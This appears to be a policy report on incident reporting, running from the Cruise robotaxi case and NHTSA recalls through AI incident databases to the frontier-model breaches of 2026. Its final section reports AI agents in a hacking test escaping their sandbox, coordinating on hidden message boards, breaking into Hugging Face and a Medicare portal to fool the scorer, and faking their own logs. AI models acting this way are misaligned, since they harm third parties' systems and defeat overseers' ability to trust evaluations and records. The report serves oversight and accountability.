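On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) attributed the dragging to the car's software, which had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and was designed to pull over out of traffic after one.

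Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise gave the agency the full video the same day. The written report it filed that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The ten-day update on October 11 left it out too. Cruise first reported the dragging in writing on November 3, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

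The incomplete report still helped prompt NHTSA to open an inquiry on October 16 into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency's closing summary, lists the October 2 report among the four that led to the inquiry. The others were another crash report under the standing order and two public reports of cars intruding on people in crosswalks. Investigators could then ask for much more than the standing order requires. Cruise identified 2,759 reports about its cars' behavior around pedestrians or after collisions, including 1,113 conflicts with pedestrians. Five of those were collisions, and three caused injuries.

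California acted before the federal inquiry had produced anything. On October 24, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, effective immediately. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department could act this quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate, and the rules allowed immediate suspension when the department found an unreasonable risk. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless fleet across the country.

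Under US vehicle law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and fix it. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency can order a recall after giving it a chance to respond. Cruise filed its own recall on November 7, covering all 950 copies of its driverless software. Cruise or GM owned every car, so there were no customers to notify. Cruise said the remedy, a software update, would have kept the car still on October 2. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reported the company's estimate that, without the update, its cars might have another collision as dangerous as this one about once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A drug regulator working only from reports could not calculate such a rate, because it would have no denominator equivalent to miles driven.

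The penalties for the false reports came separately and later. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept at least two years of extra oversight. Under the consent order, it had to report every 90 days on its software updates, its cars' known traffic violations, and the miles they had driven in each zip code. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement that let prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise broke the terms.

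NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2025, citing the recall and that Cruise had stopped operating. The case shows that a regulator can act on a report that leaves out the worst part of an accident, provided it has other evidence, in this case the video. NHTSA would have had much less evidence if the dragging had been recorded only in private company logs, where most evidence about an AI model's behavior is kept.

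### Slow recalls and repairs that don't hold

Cruise's recall took five weeks, but an earlier inquiry into the company lasted 20 months. In December 2022 NHTSA began investigating hard braking after three reports of crashes in which another road user hit a Cruise car from behind. The company answered questions for almost a year, then presented data suggesting that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. In July 2024 the agency still asked Cruise to file a recall, based on software updates the company had already made. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) put the defect and its remedy on the public record and covered 1,194 cars, none of which were still running the faulty software.

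More recent cases have moved faster. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Avride, another operator of automated cars, after identifying 16 crashes, all involving cars with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. By August 20 the agency had received a recall of 223 vehicles whose software could change lanes without yielding, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Avride said its incidents had been falling relative to mileage, and Cruise had offered the same sort of defense over braking, but in neither case did a low or falling rate prevent a recall.

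Waymo's recall shows why someone needs to check a repair afterwards. The company recalled its robotaxi software because cars were illegally passing stopped school buses, and said it had finished the update by November 17, 2025. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on November 6, 2026 into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents behind the inquiry happened after the November 17 completion date. In one, a car stopped behind a bus in Austin, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

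The standing order would not have caught these failures, because it covers only crashes and the cars didn't hit anything. Austin's school district documented 19 illegal passes during the 2025 school year and wrote to the regulators. A regulator that relied only on mandatory company reports could have overlooked dangerous near misses that kept recurring.

### What carries over to AI

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that systems usually serve either learning or accountability, because the two call for opposite designs. People report more freely if nobody can punish them for it, as in aviation's confidential system, but a regulator needs to know whose product failed before it can order repairs. Mandatory reports therefore usually go to a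 regulator, and in most industries they mainly cover severe harm. Manufacturers' reports to the FDA also cover device malfunctions that hurt nobody, and reports under NHTSA's standing order also cover minor crashes.

Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting changes what companies do. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's 2023 finding that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 percent on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The wording of the rule also mattered. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1 percent fewer complaints about data breaches. Carmakers have also exploited vague rules, denying in past NHTSA investigations that faults were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for the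 fault in question.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, argues for collecting adverse-event reports on frontier AI. Whether these reports could lead to binding action depends on conditions that medicine and transport largely meet but AI only partly meets.

A regulator first has to know which product failed. A drug has a name and a fixed formula, and Cruise could count its 950 affected systems from its release records. A frontier developer also knows which version of a model it is running, so the product can in principle be identified, but the person harmed often doesn't know which model was involved. Wei and Heim expect more services to combine models from several developers, and they cite a European Commission poll in which 81 percent of consumers with a faulty product had told the retailer or service provider, 26 percent the manufacturer and only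 10 percent a government agency. An AI report could easily reach a company that didn't build the model, or never reach the regulator. Even a report that reached the right place would be hard to compare with others. Drug regulators code reactions with a standard medical vocabulary, which lets them calculate a reporting ratio. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no agreement on how to analyze AI incident data or compare it over time.

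A developer that runs a model on its own servers can count users and requests, much as Cruise counted miles. Outsiders cannot see those figures, but a regulator could demand them, as NHTSA did in the consent order. Nobody can count the uses of a model that people download and run themselves. AI can also harm people who never used it, such as the target of a scam. In this respect, Wei and Heim find pesticides a closer comparison than most products. Pesticides harm both farm workers and distant consumers, and reports about them come from poison control centers, doctors, laboratories, state governments and agriculture itself.

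Regulators mostly lack the legal power to compel a recall of AI systems. The FDA and NHTSA apply their existing powers to AI in medical devices and cars, an approach Bommasani and colleagues favor where it suffices. No US agency has a recall power written for general-purpose models, but the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission one.

Even with such a power, a regulator would have trouble deciding what counts as a repair. Cruise could say that its updated car would have stayed still on October 2, but Wei and Heim note that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model than security flaws are to patch. The developer of a coding agent that deletes databases might be able to show only that the agent now does so less often. A recall order would therefore have to specify how rare the failure must become before the model can return to use.

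## What do existing AI incident databases record, and what do they miss?

To set a limit on how often an AI failure may happen, a regulator would need to know how often it happens now, and no public AI incident database can supply that figure. The databases hold thousands of events that someone chose to publicize, so they are good evidence that a failure mode exists but weak evidence of how common it is.

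### Six public collections

At least four other collections exist besides the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later opened to the public, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The MIT AI Incident Tracker labels entries from the AI Incident Database by cause and type of risk. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, lists the AI Vulnerability Database, which covers weaknesses rather than events. The newest collection, described in *The Agent Incident Registry* by Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), covers AI agents. These systems produce text and also act through tools such as a browser, a code editor or a customer's account.

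None of the six can oblige anyone to do anything. In the table, a dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Collection | Source of entries | What one entry is | Checks before entry | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News, court filings, official documents; anyone may submit | An event with alleged harm or near harm | Editors check that a source supports the event, but don't rule on the allegation | Highest entry number 1828 (November 2026) |
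| AIAAIC Repository | Public sources; anyone may submit | An incident or controversy | Curators select entries by hand | — |
| OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* | A worldwide news feed | An incident or hazard | Language models sort the stories; the OECD doesn't verify them | About 18,935 (November 2026) |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Entries in the AI Incident Database | One of those entries, with labels | Software assigns the labels | 988 labeled entries (July 2026) |
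| AI Vulnerability Database | — | A weakness in an AI system | — | — |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of public source | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | A curator needs a retrieved source and a quotation; a second person reviews | 487 (September 2026) |

The sizes of the databases are not comparable. The AI Incident Database's 1828 is an entry number, not a count, and one entry can cover several reports. Sean McGregor, who runs the organization behind the database, put the number of reports at 6,173 in a May 2026 talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. Editors decide by hand whether a new report describes a known event. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested software that would suggest likely matches to the editors. The 3,805 reports in its data described 815 incidents.

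The OECD's monitor is about ten times larger, mostly because of how it collects and classifies news. According to the OECD, a commercial news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models read a summary of each AI-related event and class it as an incident, a hazard or neither. They then classify every article about the event in the same way, and if the articles suggest a different label, the event gets the most common one. The OECD reports around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

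This method produces many entries that few people would call AI failures. In November 2026, the OECD monitor's hazards included Norway's limits on new data centers, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components, and a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years. The OECD's published explanation for another entry shows that the models labeled a story about layoffs an incident while describing the information as "unverified and anonymous".

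The two databases also split events differently. The OECD's system collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A lawsuit filed months after an accident could therefore become a second entry, whereas under Atherton and McGregor's rules it is another report on the original incident.

The MIT labels organize existing entries but add no new events. According to the AI Incident Database, 958 of the 988 labeled entries concern systems already in use and 22 concern systems before release. This split mainly reflects the database's rules, which normally leave out failures that stay inside testing, so it doesn't show that AI rarely fails before release.

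### How the Agent Incident Registry admits a record

The registry is the most careful attempt so far to separate harm that happened from harm that someone showed to be possible. Kumar and colleagues searched other incident databases, security advisories, researchers' write-ups, press reports, court records and a dozen other kinds of source for events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026, and found 602 candidates. To find duplicates, the team looked for shared identifiers, quotations, vendors, dates and titles, and a curator decided each possible match. Merging removed 115 duplicates and left 487 records.

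The curator admitted a record only when a word-for-word quotation from a web page the team had retrieved established the event or weakness. Another 52 leads lacked this support, and the team excluded them from every statistic. It rated 457 records as high-confidence and gave the other 30 a medium rating because they rest on secondary reports.

The registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), calls it "verified", which overstates how much was checked. Kumar and colleagues explain that a quotation proves that a source made a claim, not that every detail is true. The registry's curator checks whether a suitable source reported an attack, while CISA's analysts check whether the attack really happened. A second person later reviewed all 487 records but could see the curator's labels, so the review can catch slips but can't show whether two people working separately would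 have chosen the same labels.

Each record notes whether a real party suffered actual harm. The Replit database deletion of July 2025 counts as realized harm. In June 2025, researchers revealed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data even if the user never clicked on it, but this flaw doesn't count because nobody documented harm to a customer. A separate field records who acted. The agent acted in 380 records and was the target in 69, and in 36 a person acted on something the AI had produced. A catalog meant to trigger repairs would need such a field to help decide who should make them.

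One record can represent very different amounts of damage. A malware campaign with thousands of victims gets one record, and so does the deletion of a single database.

### Why 38 percent is not the risk of using an agent

Across the registry, 184 of 487 records involve realized harm, or 38 percent. The figure depends almost entirely on how the events became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm | Share |
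|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure, with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

In a responsible disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw so that the vendor can fix it. Almost none of these disclosures involve harm, because usually no one has exploited the flaw yet. The five exceptions in the last two groups are unusual. In one research demonstration, for example, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

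Suppose that next year researchers published another 285 disclosures and demonstrations, doubling those two groups, and that five of the new records involved harm. The share of all records involving harm would fall from 38 to 24 percent (189 of 772), even though no agent had become safer.

The 95 percent figure for safety failures is also a poor measure of risk. Accidents often become public because they caused harm, and there is usually nothing to publish when an agent works properly or a safeguard stops it in time. To estimate the risk of using an agent, you would have to divide the number of harmful events by the total number of tasks agents carried out, and the registry has no data on those tasks.

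A few prolific publishers can also change the results. Kumar and colleagues looked separately at 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, and found realized harm in 24 percent. One security-research website was the first source for 75 of those records, none of which involved realized harm. Excluding that site's records raises the share with realized harm to 31 percent, and excluding records from the ten largest sources raises it to 40 percent.

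The registry's figures on autonomy are the easiest to misread. They aren't strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because the mix of disclosure routes differs between levels of autonomy. Among the same 336 records, the share with realized harm was 8 percent for assistants, 8 percent for tools that need a person's approval, 24 percent for semi-autonomous systems and 54 percent for fully autonomous ones. All but two of the records on approval-based tools are disclosures or demonstrations, while 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous systems are attacks in the wild or safety failures. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full registry so that each group had the same mix of disclosure routes, the four shares became 42, 41, 34 and 45 percent. Those figures rest partly on groups of one or two records, so they don't show that autonomy is harmless either.

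The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. The InjecAgent benchmark measures whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material their tools return. All 1,054 of its cases involve an attacker. The registry records 92 failures that involved no attacker, including agents that ran destructive commands or published things nobody had asked them to publish. An agent could therefore pass every InjecAgent case and still delete a customer's database. A few well-documented events are enough to show such a gap, even without a failure rate.

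Everyone who wrote the study works for Anaconda, a software company that sells security products for AI agents. Anaconda (2026) announced on August 4 that it had acquired Enkrypt AI, the security firm whose name is on the registry. A company that sells protection against agent failures benefits from a long and alarming list of them. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and its repeated warnings against reading 38 percent as a risk go against the company's commercial interest. But the curator made many judgment calls, and a planned corrections process, independent of the employer, was not yet running when the team froze the data. Enkrypt AI reserves all rights to the dataset for now, though it promises an open license.

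### A comparison with compulsory crash reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where a public incident database can be compared with a nearly complete record. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

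The database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the state received between zero and 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.123, where 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no linear relationship. Because news coverage takes time, Abraham and colleagues also tried shifting one series by up to six months. The highest correlation, at a two-month shift, was only 0.199, and no shift produced a statistically significant result.

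They then sorted each month into one of six phases borrowed from epidemiology, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". Months fell in the same phase in both the database and the state's records 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. The compulsory reports also showed shifts in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023 that did not appear in the database.

The comparison is not entirely fair because the database also includes a few incidents from outside California and some in which a human driver was supervising a Tesla. The paper also describes the period as 85 months, although its dates span only 74, so the exact correlation is somewhat uncertain. The large gap in the counts doesn't depend on either problem. McGregor, who founded the database, co-wrote the paper, so the team had no obvious reason to make the database look bad.

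Without mileage data, even a complete list of crashes would not show whether self-driving cars were crashing less often per mile. From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly number of self-driving incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more miles. Incidents per million miles therefore appeared to fall, though the decline was not statistically significant.

Few other uses of AI have a denominator as good as miles driven. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the number of people who "starred", or bookmarked, eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A star doesn't show whether the person ran the software or how many fake videos they made with it.

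The OECD has tried dividing the number of incidents by the volume of AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the OECD's incident monitor, reported that incidents were rising but that their share of all AI-related news events was stable. By November, the monitor's front page stated that this share had fallen. The ratio helps correct for journalists' growing interest in AI, but it can fall just because newspapers print more stories about AI companies' stock prices. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) instead tracks how media attention moves between 14 themes.

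### Which failures stay out of the databases

Most collections depend heavily on journalists and on what their editors can read. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people and is unlikely to suffer a tenth of the world's AI harm. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that manipulated videos around an election there led editors to look more closely at the local press, working backwards in time. Many of the events had received little or no attention abroad. An editor who did the same for Slovenia or Ghana might find just as many. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and relied on the AI Incident Database's English summaries for some events in other languages, so their registry has some of the same gaps.

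Harm spread thinly over many people is even harder to record. Job applicants whom an algorithm has unfairly marked down usually don't know the algorithm exists. If a researcher later proved that a hiring tool had wrongly rejected one applicant in 200, the AI Incident Database would normally file the study as an "issue", not an incident, because it identifies a pattern rather than a specific event. The Agent Incident Registry excludes conventional eligibility and ranking software. Even when a database includes such a case, the number of entries doesn't show how many people were affected. In July 2026, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and these bans became a single entry, Incident 1585.

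Companies' own monitoring does not fill this gap. Yan and colleagues (2025) found that people caught 38.3 percent of cloud-service incidents and monitors caught the other 61.7 percent. The data omit failures that both monitors and customers missed, so the monitors' true share could be lower. Customers can also notice a broken cloud service much more easily than a slightly biased decision. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that finding some of these diffuse harms depends entirely on reports from the people affected.

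Much business use of AI never becomes public either. Crane chose to reveal what had happened to PocketOS, but a company that loses its own data to an agent has little to gain from telling its customers. Whether an incident is recorded also depends on who the victim is. In November 2026 the OECD monitor listed an incident in which Claude deleted a University of Chicago law professor's lecture notes, although the professor later got the files back. An office worker with the same problem would probably have called the IT department, and no journalist would have heard about it. Openness can even make a company look worse than its competitors. Kumar and colleagues reject using the registry to rank vendors, partly because vendors with well-developed disclosure programs are more visible in it.

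The inclusion rules exclude most failures inside laboratories. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out benchmark failures, errors with no consequences beyond testing, and security demonstrations that hurt nobody. This is sensible for a record of real-world harm, since developers provoke failures in tests every day. But it means the public record may contain nothing about a dangerous behavior until it has left the laboratory, as happened in several of the frontier-model incidents of 2026.

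### Open models and the limits of reporting by developers

Open-weight models are AI models that anyone can download and run. Their developers can't see what people do with them, so a rule requiring only developers to report incidents would miss nearly everything that goes wrong. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, describes this problem. The memo responds to New York's RAISE Act, which defines the models it covers by the money and computing power needed to train them.

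Their most worrying example is from June 2026, when University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. If someone released such a worm, no company would have records of the models' use on its servers, and the models would not need to be anywhere near the frontier.

Matias and Zhang argue that the size of a model's training run is a poor measure of the danger from agents built on it. They would instead consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can reach. They also want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that adapt and deploy a model as well as its developer. This would help with, say, a clinic's scheduling agent built on a downloaded model, because the clinic and its software supplier both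 know they are running it. It would do little about criminals, who won't file reports, so investigators would still depend on victims and security firms in those cases.

In their memo, Matias and Zhang also say they expect disclosures of AI incidents to be unreliable until someone develops an agreed reporting standard. They believe the New York law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and propose infrastructure that makes reporting easier, along with strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also warn that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can encourage models to mislead testers and incident investigators. If they are right, an investigator could not rely on an agent's own explanation of why it deleted a database.

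### Estimating how many events nobody recorded

In principle, researchers can estimate the total number of AI incidents from two lists of them using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later take a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population.

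Suppose that one database lists 300 events from a given year, a second lists 200, and 60 appear in both. The first database has then found 60 of the second's 200 events, or 30 percent. If it has also found 30 percent of all events, the total is 300 divided by 0.3, which is 1,000. In general:

estimated total = (events on list A × events on list B) ÷ events on both lists

If one list contains 300 events, another contains 200, and 60 appear on both, the estimated total is 300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000. The two lists together contain 440 different events, so about 560 would be missing from both.

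The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make an event more likely to be on the other. AI incident databases badly violate this assumption because they draw on the same news coverage. A fatal crash that makes headlines will probably enter both, while an unreported failure inside an insurance company will enter neither. This makes the overlap larger than chance would produce, which lowers the estimate.

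In the extreme case, both databases contain only events that reached the news. The figure of 1,000 would then be an estimate of only those events. If one AI failure in five reached the news, the true total would be 5,000, and nothing in the two lists would reveal the other 4,000.

Copying between databases similarly lowers the estimate. Suppose there are 1,000 events and the first database has found 300. The second database's editors independently find 160, of which about 48 would also be on the first list by chance. They then copy another 40 entries from the first list. The second list now has 200 events, 88 of which are also on the first, and the estimate drops from about 1,000 to about 680. This is a realistic worry because the Agent Incident Registry used other incident databases as sources and the MIT tracker consists entirely of another database's entries.

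Another common error, failing to match records of the same event, makes the estimate too high. If editors missed 20 of the 60 shared events because the two databases described them differently, the overlap would shrink to 40 and the estimate would rise to 1,500. Careful matching can reduce this error, but it can't fix the underestimate caused by the databases' dependence on news. The underestimate is therefore the more serious problem, and 1,000 is best read as a rough minimum, provided that the matching is good.

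Kumar and colleagues found 115 duplicates among their candidates but declined to use them to estimate how many events nobody disclosed or found, because their sources overlapped and were not a random sample. A sounder estimate would need a second list that doesn't depend on publicity, such as insurance claims, customer-support records or compulsory reports. California requires such reports for self-driving cars. For general-purpose models, the nearest equivalent is in the developers' own logs.

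## How did the frontier-model failures of 2026 come to light?

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all confirmed that their models had hacked other organizations (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Most of the evidence was in the developers' logs. Outsiders learned of the cases because a victim noticed an attack, a newspaper asked questions, or a developer searched its old records and chose to disclose what it found. A catalog built from public sources would have recorded many of the facts weeks or months late, and some would have been wrong.

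### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models ran as agents that were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet. On July 8 they got online, and from July 11 to July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

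According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent also copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, or 93 percent, were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the breach. The attack couldn't have improved their scores. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring software would have accepted, but they wrongly believed that the software would also check how they had found it.

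Hugging Face itself discovered the intrusion and cut off the agents' access on July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it didn't know which model was responsible, so a report to a catalog that day would have lacked the developer's name.

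OpenAI also didn't know at first that its agents had breached Hugging Face. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research network, where agents were still breaking into new systems. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found the first link between this activity and Hugging Face: Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Neither company could have identified the cause so quickly from its own records. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

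### Three missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. In late May, an internal team found some cases of forbidden internet access and saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the board and probing the internal network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

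The third warning came on July 5, after heavy use by the agents crashed an internal service that supplied them with software. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and blocked the known weaknesses, and OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7. The repair closed one route to the internet but didn't change the behavior that led agents to look for routes, and by July 8 they had found another and built a new message board.

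OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. So people inside the company had detected the failure, but what they knew didn't reach the people who could have acted on it.

OpenAI did promptly report the software flaw that the agents had used, telling the maker of the internal service about it on July 6. Software flaws have an established reporting route, and another flaw that agents found in the same product later received a CVE number. There was no comparable route for reporting that a group of agents had taken over a server to cheat on a test. If a catalog had required reports of such near misses, the June or July event might have been on file before the attack, though Hugging Face would have had at most two weeks to use the report.

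### What METR established

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own findings the same day. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

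About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that one or two agents had earlier been thought responsible. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks.

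METR also found that the models broke in mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could try to fool it. OpenAI (2026) had initially said that they broke in to obtain test solutions. Some agents took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others.

The agents also did extensive research on how to alter the logs of their own actions, which are the main evidence for anyone investigating an AI failure. METR estimates that more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately faked. All the fakes it found were small tests and easy to spot, but the agents had begun to learn how to falsify their logs.

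### What METR could not establish

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13 and to seven agreed questions, one of which it had added itself. Those dates excluded the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own network after July 13. METR also did not examine whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone else, how the behavior arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. A catalog meant to impose a duty to mitigate would especially need answers to the last two questions.

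METR could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems, and it couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied another 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR believes it ended up with slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board during the breach. OpenAI deserves credit for continuing to supply data, but an investigator of a less cooperative company might have received only the first set.

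Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so the researchers had to use AI for most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. METR noticed no lies but couldn't rule them out. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the accounts of what individual agents were thinking.

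METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the text notes it. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, a worry that an investigator with a legal right to enter wouldn't need to have. This affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but METR stands by its conclusions.

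The companies' accounts changed too. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its statements about the length of the attack, the datasets and third parties. Such corrections are normal in a complex investigation, but they mean that a catalog entry needs dated revisions. An entry written on July 21 and never updated would have given the wrong motive and omitted the scale.

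Even the August reports were incomplete. In a follow-up letter to OpenAI, the office of US Representative Casar asked how many times in the past year an internal model had exceeded its authorized limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. The office also complained that OpenAI had acknowledged earlier events in May and June without counting or describing them.

### The Medicare statistics portal

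After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its records of past training and testing. By July 28 it had found that, during the breach, its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They had entered a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI said at the time that it had found nothing else as severe as the breach.

By August 12, the search had turned up a break-in at an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. An OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. On June 19, Australian time, it broke into the portal and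 retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. The agent or others like it reached four Australian government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

OpenAI didn't tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, about the Medicare breach until September 10. It had already known about the breach for at least two weeks when it published its long report on Hugging Face on August 26. OpenAI later said it had wanted to finish investigating first so that it could give a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared early findings sooner.

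The notice was an email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody at Services Australia saw it until the following afternoon, and staff took until September 15 to confirm the weakness. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, so the government was responsible for some of the delay. A reporting system needs an address that the right people monitor, and developers need to know that address.

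OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the breach after finding it. That would at best have just met the FDA's 30-day deadline for most device injuries, and it would have missed NHTSA's five-day deadline for serious crashes by more than three weeks. The shorter deadline seems a better model for a break-in, because the victim may still have a weakness that someone else could use.

### Google's Gemini test

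In May 2026, the outside security firm Irregular was testing the hacking ability of Google's Gemini when the model entered the systems of three real companies. Google said that Gemini had mistaken them for part of the exercise and had stopped in all three cases. The model reportedly retrieved no information, and Kerns writes that the test had apparently been set up incorrectly.

Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal approached it in September. It attributed the incident to "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer doesn't want. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, told The Verge that the model had "acted appropriately", a remark repeated in Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026).

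Google may be right about the model's reasoning, but that was a poor reason not to publicize the case. When a model enters a company's system without permission, the company wants to know how it happened, whatever the model's reasoning was. If a catalog listed only misalignment, it would be up to the developer to decide which cases qualified, and the developer knows the most about the model's reasoning but also has the most to lose. Others could more easily check a rule based on what happened, such as "a model entered a system without permission".

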